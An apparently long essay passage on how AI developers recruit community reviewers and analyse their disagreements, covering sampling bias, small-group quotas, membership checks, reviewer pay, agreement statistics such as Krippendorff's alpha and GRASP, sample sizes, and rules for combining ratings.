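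The call reaches only people connected to the network that sends it out. Sheppard and colleagues warn that members of Queer in AI mostly live in richer countries and speak English, so a project that recruits there will hear more from people with historical advantages. Recruiting at cultural events also overrepresents some members of a group. The Post's pollster dismissed a survey by the sociologist James Fenelon because it questioned people at powwows and related events around Cleveland. If powwow visitors resemble the frequent participants in the 2020 study, a panel recruited at powwows would have overstated the share of Native Americans offended by the team's name by about 18 percentage points.

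In *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026) see more promise in existing online communities, because their members have shared norms and ways of settling disputes. Strangers on a crowdwork platform usually have neither. But the same norms can drive people away, so a forum's regulars may agree partly because those who disagreed have left.

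A survey panel with quotas gives the organizer more control over how many people of each kind to include, and recruiting continues until each quota is full. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) describes how about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives discussed what makes a model politically biased and produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers. The organization itself reports more than 70% consensus across the political groups.

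Quotas are harder to fill for small groups. The Post had to interview about 50 adults for each Native American it found, so a general panel would need some 5,000 people to yield 100. Annotation software can also exclude people. Munir and colleagues report that most of it is designed for desktop computers, while roughly 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone. Researchers can also drop categories with few people in them after recruitment, which removed minority participants from 42% of experiments in one analysis that the review cites.

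Separate quotas for each characteristic can leave out important combinations. Suppose a panel on the invented religious community must have six women and six men, and six people under 40 and six over. All six women could be over 40, which would meet both quotas but leave out the younger women whom Okin wanted to hear from. A quota for every combination avoids this, but the number of places grows quickly. Two genders, three age bands, four denominations and two types of area (town and country) make 48 combinations. Even a panel with one person for each combination would not show how much people of the same kind differ.

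### Four reviewers for a language

Large projects can rely on very few people. In *Pluralis v0.1*, Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) created 6,448 prompts for testing models in six Asian countries and territories. Each prompt combines a short text with a picture, both harmless on their own. In one, a user asks whether to give a clock as a present. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds almost the same as "attending a funeral", so a model that encourages the gift gives safe advice that many people would find offensive.

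Regional teams wrote the prompts from local law, religion and custom instead of adapting an American test. Three reviewers then rated each of a sample of the models' answers, judging separately whether it was safe and whether it was culturally appropriate. The team used these ratings as the reference for developing an automated judge.

India had 12 reviewers, four for each of three languages. All eight Hindi and Tamil reviewers were Hindu, while the four Indian English reviewers were two Muslims, a Hindu and a Catholic. The team's analysis found that insensitivity about religion and mythology was a more prominent cause of inappropriate content in India than elsewhere. No Muslim reviewed the Hindi content, though one might have noticed religious mistakes that the four Hindus missed.

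A panel of four Indian reviewers could be all Hindu without anyone having excluded Muslims. About 80% of Indians are Hindu, so four chosen at random would all be Hindu 41% of the time (0.8⁴). An organizer who wants several religions represented on a panel this small has to recruit for them deliberately.

The eligibility rules narrowed the field further. Reviewers needed relevant work experience and had to be fully bilingual in English and the language they judged, which excluded everyone who speaks only Hindi or only Tamil. Nine of the project's co-authors rated the Korean-language items. Eight were graduate students and one was a researcher, and their median age was 27. They knew the language well, but young academics in Seoul and Daejeon may not notice what would embarrass an older woman in a fishing village. As co-authors, they also had a stake in whether the prompts seemed to work.

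Parrish and colleagues publish these details, so readers can see whose judgements they are relying on. They could not report the religions of the reviewers in Singapore, because the company that hired the reviewers had not asked. They also sent an anonymous questionnaire to 107 contributors in Singapore and Korea, and 34 replied. If organizers wait until the work is over to ask reviewers about themselves, they may never find out which subgroups were absent.

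### One designated lead for each community

An organisation that knows its members can avoid some of these problems by nominating a reviewer who has consulted them. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes an attempt by researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere to do this with three disability organisations. The first represents people with vision impairments in Kenya, the second represents people of short stature in Kenya, and the third represents people with dwarfism in the United States.

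The researchers wanted to measure "preferred representation", meaning how a community wants visual media to portray it. An accurate picture can still fall short of this. The Kenyan blindness organisation wanted pictures to show braille displays accurately, but it also wanted pictures of blind students in classrooms and careers, because many people in Kenya doubt that educating blind students is worthwhile.

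Each organisation spent three to four months on the project and collected 400 photographs of its community, each with a detailed description. One organisation, which represents more than 3,000 learners with vision impairments at 250 Kenyan schools and colleges, began with a workshop for 16 people, then consulted more than 50 members during visits to urban and rural schools. A project lead from the organisation guided the work and learned what members cared about, such as learners having their hands correctly placed on a device and studying beside sighted classmates.

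The researchers then ran 100 of the descriptions through each of three image generators, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. This produced 300 images per community, which the lead rated from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), although one community supplied fewer ratings. The leads gave each image a single overall rating because they could not reliably separate how well it represented people from how well the generator had drawn it. They also found it hard to compare different faults, and could not say, for example, whether treating a disabled adult as a child was worse than leaving out the disability.

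The researchers gave two main reasons for having only the lead rate the generated images. The lead had already helped the community agree on its priorities, so the ratings should reflect that agreement. Using one rater also respected the community's choice of representative. They cite Coyne's authority role, though it is debatable whether consultation alone gives someone that kind of authority. Even if it does, nobody knows how often other members would have agreed with the lead about a particular picture, because they discussed photographs and general priorities but did not rate the generated images.

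To check one lead's consistency, the researchers had the lead for the Kenyan blindness organisation rate some of the images again six months later. The weighted kappa between the two sets of ratings, an agreement score that penalizes large differences more than small ones, was 0.54. Most of the changes were of a single point. The researchers think the lead had become more observant, noticing details missed the first time, such as an implausible guide dog or a blindfold. If so, the researchers had used the less careful ratings for training. They did not repeat the check with the other two leads.

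From each lead's ratings, the researchers trained a model called a Community Scorer to predict how that lead would rate a new image. They tested it on 90 to 120 further images per community, which the same lead had rated. They measured how similarly the scorer and the lead ranked the images with Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They did the same for LLaVAScore, the strongest ready-made measure overall, which checks how well an image matches its prompt:

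| Community | Community Scorer | Same model without the lead's ratings | LLaVAScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision impairment, Kenya | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Short stature, Kenya | 0.35 | −0.06 | 0.20 |
| Dwarfism, United States | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

The model clearly learned from the ratings, but its advantage over LLaVAScore was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. It did better as a filter. When set to keep only images with a predicted rating of 4 or 5, it let through 20% to 50% of the images that the lead considered bad, while the untrained model let through at least 95%. It also discarded 10% to 31% of the good ones.

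A Community Scorer therefore predicts how one person, the designated lead, would rate an image. A developer who calls its output the community's preference has to assume that other members would rate the images as the lead did. The researchers could test this by asking 20 members to rate some of the same images independently. They could keep the lead and still learn how much one person's ratings leave out.

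### Tests that organisations write themselves

An organisation can also write its own test of how models treat a subject and publish the results. It chooses the questions as well as the answers, so it can look for problems that a developer never thought to ask about. The Collective Intelligence Project runs Weval, a service that lets groups without technical staff do this. Before Sri Lanka's local elections in 2025, it worked with Factum, a local organisation, and other civil-society groups to test models on practical questions for voters. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt supplied the local context.

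The people who write such a test seldom represent the full range of people it concerns. For a Weval test on maternal health in three Indian languages, 20 medical professionals reviewed the questions. They were well qualified to catch dangerous advice, but a woman in her first pregnancy might have noticed other faults, such as an answer that assumed she could travel to a clinic without asking her husband's family.

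Advocacy organisations also have positions to defend, and some of the people they speak for reject those positions. The National Congress of American Indians, the oldest and largest organisation representing tribal communities, opposed the Washington team's name. *Washington Post conducts poll on Native views of racist mascot* (2016) quotes a joint statement that the organisation's executive director and an Oneida leader issued after the 2016 poll. They called the result evidence of Native Americans' resilience and said it did not give the league the right to profit from a slur. Some of the people the Post interviewed resented the campaign against the name. Judy Ann Joyner, a retired nurse with a part-Shawnee and part-Wyandot grandmother, complained that everyone had to conform because one person in a hundred had a problem.

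Suppose chatbots had existed in 2016 and the organisation had published a test that failed any model for using the team's name without criticism. A developer that adopted the test would have sided with the organisation against 90% of the Post's respondents. A developer that relied on the Post's poll instead would have approved a word that half the respondents in the 2020 survey found offensive. The organisation could reply, as its officials did about the name, that public opinion should not decide the matter. That is a respectable argument about what a model ought to say, but the test would not measure what most Native Americans think.

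The same problem can arise with a faith organisation. Suppose a church's national office writes 100 questions about its teaching on marriage and marks each answer against official doctrine. The results would reliably show whether a model knows the doctrine. But if the office published them as a measure of how fairly the model treats believers, the model would score as less fair for mentioning that many believers disagree. A developer can still use the test if it treats the organisation's definitions as one party's view, checks individual questions with members who reject those definitions, and reports the organisation's name beside the score. A test built from questions that models are likely to fail also does not measure how often they fail in ordinary use.

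### False claims of membership

A paid review gives people a reason to claim a membership they do not have, and a few false claims can do more damage when the group is small. Suppose 10,000 people use a platform and 2% of them belong to the group an organizer wants. All 200 members say they belong, but so do 1% of the other 9,800. Of the 298 people who claim membership, 98, or about a third, are impostors. If the group made up 20% of the platform, the same rate of false claims would make impostors only about 4% of those who claimed membership.

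Some people who make a false claim believe it. Keeler cites the American politician Elizabeth Warren, who believed a family story about Cherokee ancestry that turned out to be unfounded. Keeler also objects that the Post did not check what respondents understood by enrolment in a tribe. Asking people directly reveals neither mistake, because they believe their answers.

Organizers can discourage false claims by asking about membership before describing the work. The Post's interviewers asked respondents their race before asking about the team, so nobody could have claimed to be Native American in order to defend its name. A platform can likewise ask about membership in a general questionnaire and invite suitable people later, without advertising which answer qualifies.

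Stronger checks have drawbacks. Requiring documents excludes members who have none and may force others to disclose something they keep private. If an organisation vouches for each reviewer, the panel is limited to people the organisation knows. A conversation about the reviewer's experience is gentler and often more informative, but the interviewer should not expect every member to tell the same story.

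The most harmful way to check membership would be to judge it from the ratings. If an organizer had assumed that no real Native American could be comfortable with the team's name, and had removed every apparent member who was, the panel would have been unanimous only because the organizer had removed everyone who disagreed.

### Pay, distress and repeated requests

Pay affects what reviewers are willing to say. On crowdwork platforms, a customer can refuse to pay for work that looks wrong. According to Munir and colleagues, some workers therefore hide their own views and guess what the customer wants. An in-group reviewer who does this is of no use, because the developer needs the reviewer's own view. Before reviewers begin, organizers can promise to pay for every completed review, whatever the ratings are.

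Munir and colleagues also cite a study in which one set of contributors was 1.9 times as accurate as paid crowdworkers. They attribute the difference at one point to the contributors being volunteers and at another to their direct experience of the subject, so the figure is a weak argument for not paying people. Unpaid review also favours members who can afford to work without pay. The three disability organisations in the image study received financial support under contract, while Pluralis used volunteers to review the answers for Taiwan, Pakistan and Bangladesh. Sheppard and colleagues suggest asking contributors how they want to be acknowledged, since some may want authorship of the resulting paper as well as money.

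Reviewers may have to look at insulting or frightening portrayals of people like themselves. The two companies that supplied reviewers for Pluralis took different precautions. Welo Data asked people to opt in to sensitive material, let them withdraw without penalty and offered confidential help at any hour. DesiCrew assessed candidates' resilience in interviews, limited reviewers' screen time, rotated their tasks and gave them access to counsellors.

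Organizers can also remove the worst items before reviewers see them. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, disability specialists screened out images that were violent or sexualized, showed malformed bodies or left out the disability entirely. They also rejected images with demeaning invented features, such as pointed ears on a person with dwarfism. This spared the leads most of this material, but it also means the researchers cannot say whether the scorers would recognize it. A developer who wants a filter for extreme content has to get ratings of that content separately, from people who have agreed to see it.

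In small groups, the same few people receive most of the requests. Suppose that 200 members of a group are known to be willing to review, and that ten developers each want a panel of 20 four times a year. Each person would receive four requests a year on average, and those with unusual combinations of characteristics would receive many more, because every developer would need them to fill its quotas. Some will tire of the requests, like the Finnish sensitivity reader who stopped advertising. When they withdraw, later panels lose their experience and rely even more on those who remain.

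Developers could ask less of reviewers by sharing ratings, provided the reviewers have agreed to this and can withdraw their contributions. Zent and colleagues suggest starting with what a community has already written, such as its rules and records of past discussions, and treating this material as a legitimate form of consultation. A developer that wants to know whether a forum for autistic adults accepts a certain term could, with the community's permission, read the forum's debate about it, then ask members only about what the debate left unsettled.

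## Telling real disagreement from error and unclear questions

Even a carefully recruited panel will disagree about some items. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that many deaf people do not consider deafness a disability. A developer asks ten deaf reviewers whether the answer is acceptable, and they split five to five.

One or two of the ten reviewers may have clicked without reading. Some may have taken "many" to mean "most", or wondered whether "deaf people" includes someone who lost their hearing at 70. "Acceptable" could mean accurate, polite or good enough to publish. Or all ten may have understood the question and the answer the same way and still disagree about deafness. The developer can safely discard a careless rating, but it may most need to know about a real difference of opinion.

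| Cause of the split | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Show some items twice | A reviewer's answers change for no reason they can give |
| Ambiguous item | Add the missing context | Reviewers who see the context agree more |
| Unclear question | Rewrite the instructions | Reviewers with the new instructions agree more |
| Difference in values or experience | Ask for written reasons, then interview reviewers | Reviewers understand the item and the question alike and still disagree |

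These causes can combine. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement among reviewers, Xu and Jurgens (2026) point out that a text can be clear for one question and ambiguous for another. The vagueness of "many" matters if the developer asks whether the answer is accurate, but hardly matters if the developer asks whether it is polite.

### Reviewers who disagree with themselves

A developer can estimate carelessness by showing reviewers some items twice, far enough apart that they forget their first answer. Research that Xu and Jurgens cite found that reviewers gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If those slips were random, two reviewers with the same opinion would also disagree 25% of the time on a yes-or-no question. A panel of ten who shared an opinion would then typically produce one or two dissenting ratings. The chance of five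 or more would be below 1%, so carelessness alone is a poor explanation for the split over deafness.

Repeating only a few questions is a weak test of any one reviewer's consistency. In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked three people from a general online pool which of two AI-made pictures of disabled people seemed more negative. Each person judged 60 pairs, three of them twice, and the answers matched in eight of the nine repeats. But someone whose answers change 25% of the time would still match on all three repeats 42% of the time, compared with 6% of the time for ten repeats.

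Reviewers can change an answer for reasons other than carelessness. The lead who rated images for the Kenyan blindness organisation may have changed some ratings after six months because they noticed more the second time. It is worth asking reviewers about a change before discarding any answers.

Researchers also look for reviewers who rush or always give the same answer. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans each judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The team removed 19 reviewers for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously quickly or giving every conversation the same label. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed these ratings and others from the same project. They also flagged reviewers who disagreed with everyone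 else unusually often, and inspected all flagged reviewers' answers by hand before removing 31.

The manual inspection matters because an honest member of a dissenting minority also disagrees with everyone else unusually often. Many older statistical methods skip that step, infer one correct answer for each item, and mark reviewers down for departing from it. *NUTMEG* infers a separate answer for each subgroup, then estimates how often each reviewer departs from their own subgroup's answer. In simulations where the researchers knew how reliable each reviewer was, its estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an older method, MACE. But it still allows each subgroup only one answer per item, so a deaf reviewer who honestly disagreed with others of the same background would look careless.

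### A reviewer's own view or a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that developers should decide before collecting ratings whether reviewers should give their own views (the descriptive approach) or apply a rule (the prescriptive approach). A researcher studying what people find hateful needs the descriptive approach, while a social media company enforcing its content policy needs the prescriptive one. In Coyne's terms, a descriptive review gathers evidence about people's views, so disagreement among reviewers may be a correct result. A prescriptive review extends the developer's own judgement, so disagreement shows that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear.

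Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They randomly assigned 60 reviewers to three groups of 20, and all three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Pairs of ratings that agree | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? (with detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |
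| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Reviewers who received the short definition still disagreed with each other, and they tended to disagree about the same posts as reviewers who gave their personal feelings. They were probably still relying on their own views. A developer that gives its panel a one-sentence definition of ableism may therefore mistake the reviewers' opinions for judgments based on that definition.

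In the experiment, 26% of pairs disagreed when people were asked for their own feelings, but only 6% did when people were given detailed guidelines. Unless the guidelines also made people more careful, most of that 26% came from differing views of what counts as hateful rather than from carelessness.

High agreement shows that reviewers applied the guidelines consistently, but it doesn't show that the guidelines are good. Twenty reviewers could agree almost perfectly while applying a rule that most deaf people find insulting. Röttger and colleagues warn that whoever writes a rule may disregard minority beliefs if marginalized people have no part in writing it. In-group reviewers may therefore be more useful writing the guidelines than applying them.

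When reviewers disagree, the developer can find faults in the guidelines by having reviewers record which guideline they used for each rating, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. If two reviewers cite the same guideline but reach opposite verdicts, its wording is probably unclear. If neither can find one that applies, the guidelines have a gap. The developer can then test revised guidelines on new reviewers, randomly assigning half of them to the old version for comparison.

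### Missing context and missing reasons

In one conversation from the DICES collection, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 104 reviewers who remained after the quality checks, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Of the 23 Black reviewers, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White reviewers. Homan and colleagues suggest that Black reviewers were more sensitive to the subject because of generations of racist violence.

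That is plausible, but the conversation is also ambiguous, since the user could be visiting a historical site or making a threat. Black and White reviewers may have guessed differently about what the user meant, or they may have agreed on that but differed over how bad the cheerful reply was. A developer could test this by telling a random half of a new panel that the user was a tourist at a memorial. The gap would disappear in that half if the two groups had mainly differed over what the user meant, and would remain if they had mainly differed over the reply.

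Written reasons can separate these possibilities without a second panel. The DICES reviewers gave partial reasons by answering 16 questions about different kinds of harm. The combined score loses this information, because it counts a conversation as unsafe if the reviewer answered "yes" to any question. A reviewer who objects to misinformation and one who objects to racial bias therefore appear to agree.

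A careless reviewer can invent a reason after giving a rating, and a reviewer who finds writing difficult may leave out the most important part of their reason. A follow-up interview helps with both problems. When Chance and colleagues interviewed seven of their reviewers about reclaimed slurs, they learned about differences in upbringing and age that the ratings could not show.

Asking reviewers how confident they are is easier but much less informative, because a lone dissenter can be as confident as anyone else. In the study by Tian and colleagues, confidence averaged 4.2 out of 5 when reviewers sided with the majority and 3.9 when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

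### Perfect agreement and a score below zero

Krippendorff's alpha, the agreement score in the slur study, compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

For yes-or-no ratings, the observed disagreement *D*ₒ is the share of pairs of ratings of the same item that differ. The expected disagreement *D*ₑ is the share of pairs that differ when the pairs come from all the ratings, regardless of item. Alpha is therefore 1 when nobody disagrees and 0 when people disagree as often as chance predicts.

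Suppose five of the ten deaf reviewers grew up signing and the other five lost their hearing as adults. The five who grew up signing all accept the first of two items and reject the second, and the other five all do the reverse.

- Each item has ten ratings, which make 45 pairs. Each of the five acceptances differs from each of the five rejections, so 25 pairs disagree and *D*ₒ is 25/45, or 0.556.
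- Mixed together, the 20 ratings are ten acceptances and ten rejections. They make 190 pairs, of which 100 disagree, so *D*ₑ is 100/190, or 0.526.
- Alpha is 1 − 0.556/0.526, or about −0.06.

Alpha is 1 among the signers and 1 among the others, because nobody disagrees within either subgroup. The overall alpha is −0.06, close to the average of about 0 that ten people tossing coins would score, even though both subgroups are unanimous. The low scores in the slur study therefore don't prove that the reviewers were careless.

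Agreement scores can also be low because one answer is much more common than the other. In the hate speech experiment, 73.9% of pairs agreed when reviewers reported their own feelings. But most of the answers were the same, so chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, and kappa was only 0.20. Publishing the percentage beside the score helps readers recognize such cases.

### Comparing agreement inside and outside a group

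In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) developed a way to detect camps like these. They calculate alpha among a group's members, then a similar score for pairs of one member and one outsider. The *group association index* is the first score divided by the second. An index of 1 means that members agree with each other as much as with outsiders. A higher index suggests a shared perspective, and a lower one suggests that the group's label covers people who have more in common with outsiders than with each other.

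To check whether a result could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the demographic profiles among the reviewers, leaving each person's ratings intact, and recalculate the scores many times. If the shuffled groups rarely produce a score as extreme as the real one, the difference is statistically significant. Shuffling whole profiles is better than an ordinary test here because one person's 350 ratings are not independent of each other.

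Prabhakaran and colleagues applied this to the 104 DICES reviewers. Age and gender made no significant difference on their own, and among the racial groups only Latine reviewers had a significant index, at 1.14. Combining race with gender revealed more:

| Group | Reviewers | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
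| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men agreed with one another partly because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". White women agreed with outsiders more than with one another. An analysis by race alone would have missed both patterns, because they partly cancel out.

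The groups are very small, though. The finding about White men comes from nine people, and its index is the only one in the table that stayed significant after the researchers corrected for testing many groups. That is a good reason to recruit more White men and repeat the test, but it is weak evidence about White men in general.

The index also fails in the most extreme cases. Every signer disagreed with every reviewer who lost their hearing later, so the score across the two subgroups is −1. Dividing 1 by −1 gives an index of −1, which would usually mean that signers agree more with outsiders than with one another. The developer therefore has to look at both scores as well as the ratio.

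Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate disagreement worth keeping from disagreement that developers should remove. For example, if one platform recruited all the signers and explained the task badly, the bad explanation alone might make them agree with one another and differ from everyone else.

### Grouping reviewers by how they rate

All these comparisons require choosing the groups in advance. If reviewers who use hearing aids had rated differently from those who don't, a comparison of early and late deafness could have missed it. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) groups reviewers by their ratings and uses no demographic information. It calculates an agreement score for each pair of reviewers from the items both rated. An algorithm then clusters reviewers who tend to agree, and each cluster gets its own label for every item.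 In a set of Nigerian Pidgin tweets, for example, 11 reviewers formed clusters of three, three and five.

The researchers tried this on 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering hate speech, emotion and sentiment. Models trained on the clusters' labels outperformed models trained on majority votes or on each reviewer separately. However, the researchers compared the models' final predictions with majority-vote labels, so the results show that clusters help a model predict what most reviewers think, but don't show that the clusters preserved minority opinions.

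The number of clusters is also somewhat arbitrary. Belay and colleagues base it on the smallest number of ratings that any item received, and prefer an odd number to avoid ties. But people may hold two views or ten on an item with three ratings, and the algorithm will find three clusters even if everyone shares the same opinion. Members of a cluster will also agree on the ratings that put them there, so the developer needs new items to find out whether the cluster is real. If it is, interviews can show what its members have in common.

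### Estimates for small subgroups

When a subgroup has only a few reviewers, its average can be far from the true figure by chance. Ignoring the subgroup would be one mistake, and taking its average at face value would be another. Multilevel models allow a compromise called partial pooling, which pulls a small subgroup's estimate towards the overall average. In the simplest case, the estimate is

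*w* × (subgroup average) + (1 − *w*) × (overall average), where *w* = *n* / (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of reviewers in the subgroup, and *k* is the variance between people in the same subgroup divided by the variance between subgroups. In the earlier example of the insulting sentence, those variances were 0.24 and 0.01, so *k* is 24. Suppose 40% of all reviewers object to an item but 60% of one subgroup do. If the subgroup has ten reviewers, *w* is 0.29 and the estimate for the subgroup is 46%. If it has 100, the estimate is 56%. A real difference therefore still shows in the estimate when the subgroup has enough reviewers, but pooling understates it when the subgroup is small.

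Homan and colleagues used multilevel models to analyse 252 reviewers' ratings of 1,340 conversations. They estimated how strict each reviewer was, how alarming each conversation was, and the effects of race, gender, age and education. They pooled the estimates for reviewers and conversations, but left those for racial groups mostly unpooled.

As in the GRASP analysis, race and gender mattered more in combination than separately. The odds that an East Asian woman called a conversation unsafe were a little under half those for a White man, while South Asian women were more likely than White reviewers to see a problem. Country may explain part of the result for South Asian women, because reviewers came from both India and the United States and the statistical models did not include country. The 104 reviewers in the GRASP analysis were also among the 252 in this one, so the similarity between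 the results is weaker support than it would be if the reviewers were different.

Ten of the reviewers were Indigenous, a category that combined American Indians, Alaska Natives, Indigenous Mexicans, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. Homan and colleagues report that education affected these reviewers' ratings differently from other reviewers' ratings. Each reviewer rated hundreds of conversations, so the ratings are good evidence about those ten people. But splitting them by education leaves only a handful in each group, too few to support a conclusion about Indigenous people.

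### How many reviewers and items

A standard formula gives the smallest gap between two equal subgroups that a comparison can reliably detect:

*d* = 2.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the share of all reviewers who object to an item and *n* is the number of reviewers in each subgroup. The 2.8 allows a 5% chance of finding a gap that does not exist and an 80% chance of finding one that does. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict patients' medical risks, applies the formula to each comparison separately instead of setting one target for all, because some of its subgroups are tiny. If half of all reviewers object to a single item, the formula gives these approximate results:

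| Reviewers in each subgroup | Smallest gap reliably detectable |
|---|---|
| 10 | 63 percentage points |
| 25 | 40 |
| 50 | 28 |
| 100 | 20 |
| 400 | 10 |

The gap between Black and White reviewers over the lynching tree was 34 points, with about 25 people in each group. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7 to 60 points, so the true gap could be small or very large. The researchers also chose that conversation from hundreds as an illustration, and some large gaps would appear by chance among that many.

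Averaging over more items makes a subgroup's average more precise, but only up to a point. Suppose that all reviewers rate the same items, and that their objection rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If each rating also has independent noise with a variance of 0.2, the variance of the subgroup's average is 0.15²/*n* + 0.2/(*nm*), where *n* is the number of reviewers in the subgroup and *m* is the number of items. Adding items shrinks only the second term.

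| Reviewers in each subgroup | Items | Smallest average gap reliably detectable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 26 percentage points |
| 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 19 |
| 40 | 100 | 10 |

Going from 100 items to 1,000 reduces the detectable gap by one point, while going from ten reviewers to 40 halves it. With these figures, a developer that wants to report an average difference of ten points needs about 40 reviewers in each subgroup and 100 shared items. To report a ten-point difference on one item, it needs about 400 reviewers in each subgroup. Weighting the ratings afterwards usually raises the number of reviewers needed. Comparing many subgroups also raises it, unless the developer chooses a few comparisons in advance.

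Many reviewers per item also help when developers compare models. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated tests between a good model and a slightly worse one. Five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items, a comparison of the models' average errors needed at least 25 ratings per item. The simulations did not account for one person usually rating many items, so real panels may need more.

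Some groups cannot supply 40 reviewers for each subgroup. The developer can still collect and publish individual objections with their reasons, as long as it does not present them as a measured difference between subgroups.

### Which disagreements to preserve

Once a developer has ruled out carelessness and confusion, it must decide which remaining disagreements to preserve. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that disagreement is worth preserving when it can improve what people know. People with different backgrounds notice different things, and those who expect a challenge look harder for evidence. Disagreement among well-informed people is also a reason to be less confident, even for someone who cannot tell who is right.

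They argue that this applies to factual questions as well as matters of taste. In one of their examples, only one evaluator sees a privacy risk, because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with the model's output. A majority vote would discard her rating, even though it is the most useful one on the panel.

Fazelpour and Fleisher think that some minority opinions deserve different treatment from others. They give particular importance to people who have achieved what standpoint epistemology calls a standpoint, through critical reflection, and recommend working with community leaders, experts and advocacy groups to find them. They also recommend asking reviewers to justify their ratings. Poor reasoning is a reason to give a rating less weight, and a conclusion that several people reach by independent routes deserves more weight.

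The advice about leaders and advocacy groups could suppress the disagreement it is meant to protect. People who join an advocacy group are more likely to share its positions. An autistic person who wants a cure may never have joined one, or may have left over that issue. If the developer treats involvement in advocacy as what makes a perspective valuable, it will discount this person's rating before hearing the reasons for it. Táíwò's worry about elite capture also applies, because leaders are often among the group's most advantaged members.

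Fazelpour and Fleisher could reply that they recommend leaders and advocates because such people are likely to have relevant knowledge, and that they never suggest others lack it. They also advise asking for reasons, which is a safeguard because the developer can examine a nominee's reasons and a stranger's in the same way. Asking for reasons is therefore a better test than involvement in advocacy, provided the developer does not mistake eloquence for knowledge.

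Some disagreements would remain even if everyone gave excellent reasons. Two deaf reviewers may know all the same facts about deafness and still disagree about whether it is a disability. Their disagreement is itself a fact about deaf people, and if the developer discards one of the ratings, its chatbot may give users a false account of what deaf people think.

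## Weighting reviewers and combining their ratings

When reviewers understand an item the same way but still disagree about it, the developer needs a rule for turning their ratings into a verdict. Different rules can produce opposite verdicts from the same ratings.

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot whether their 40-year-old sister should seek an autism assessment. The chatbot answers that someone who has coped until 40 probably has little to gain from a diagnosis. The developer asks 40 autistic reviewers whether the answer is harmful. Among the people the panel should represent, 70% were diagnosed as children and 30% as adults. But the developer recruited through a forum that mostly attracts people diagnosed as adults, so that group makes up 75% of the panel.

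| Diagnosis | Share of the group | Reviewers | Reviewers who call the answer harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| In childhood | 70% | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| In adulthood | 30% | 30 | 24 (80%) |

Four simple rules give three different results:

| Rule | Working | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 26 of 40 = 65% | Harmful |
| Majority vote, weighted to population shares | 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 38% | Not harmful |
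| Protect the worst-affected subgroup | The higher of 20% and 80% | Harmful |
| Require a majority in both subgroups | 20% in one, 80% in the other | None |

Majority vote assumes that the panel already has the right mix of people. Here the mix, and therefore the verdict, depends on where the developer advertised. Weighting gives every member of the group an equal say, assuming that the ten reviewers with a childhood diagnosis rate answers as others diagnosed in childhood would. Protecting the worst-affected subgroup assumes that an answer is unacceptable if most members of any subgroup, however small, find it harmful. Requiring a majority in both subgroups assumes that neither should overrule the other, and that the developer can manage without a verdict when they disagree.

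### What majority vote discards

Majority vote reduces the panel's 40 ratings to the word "harmful". A model trained on that label gets no sign that 14 reviewers disagreed.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined this loss in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 online posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed about nearly half of the posts. The test set contained 950 posts with split ratings. For 42.6% of these, nobody chose "normal", so the crowdworkers disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or offensive.

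The paper emphasizes this boundary, but the other 57.4% may matter more. For each of those posts, at least one reviewer found it normal and at least one found it objectionable.

The reviewers also highlighted the words that led to their choice. When one reviewer chose "hateful" and another chose "offensive", they usually highlighted much the same words, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same ones. Muhumuza and colleagues infer that the reviewers understood the posts the same way but had different thresholds for calling one hateful. That is plausible, but a careless reviewer would also highlight an obvious slur, and three ratings per post are too few to rule out carelessness.

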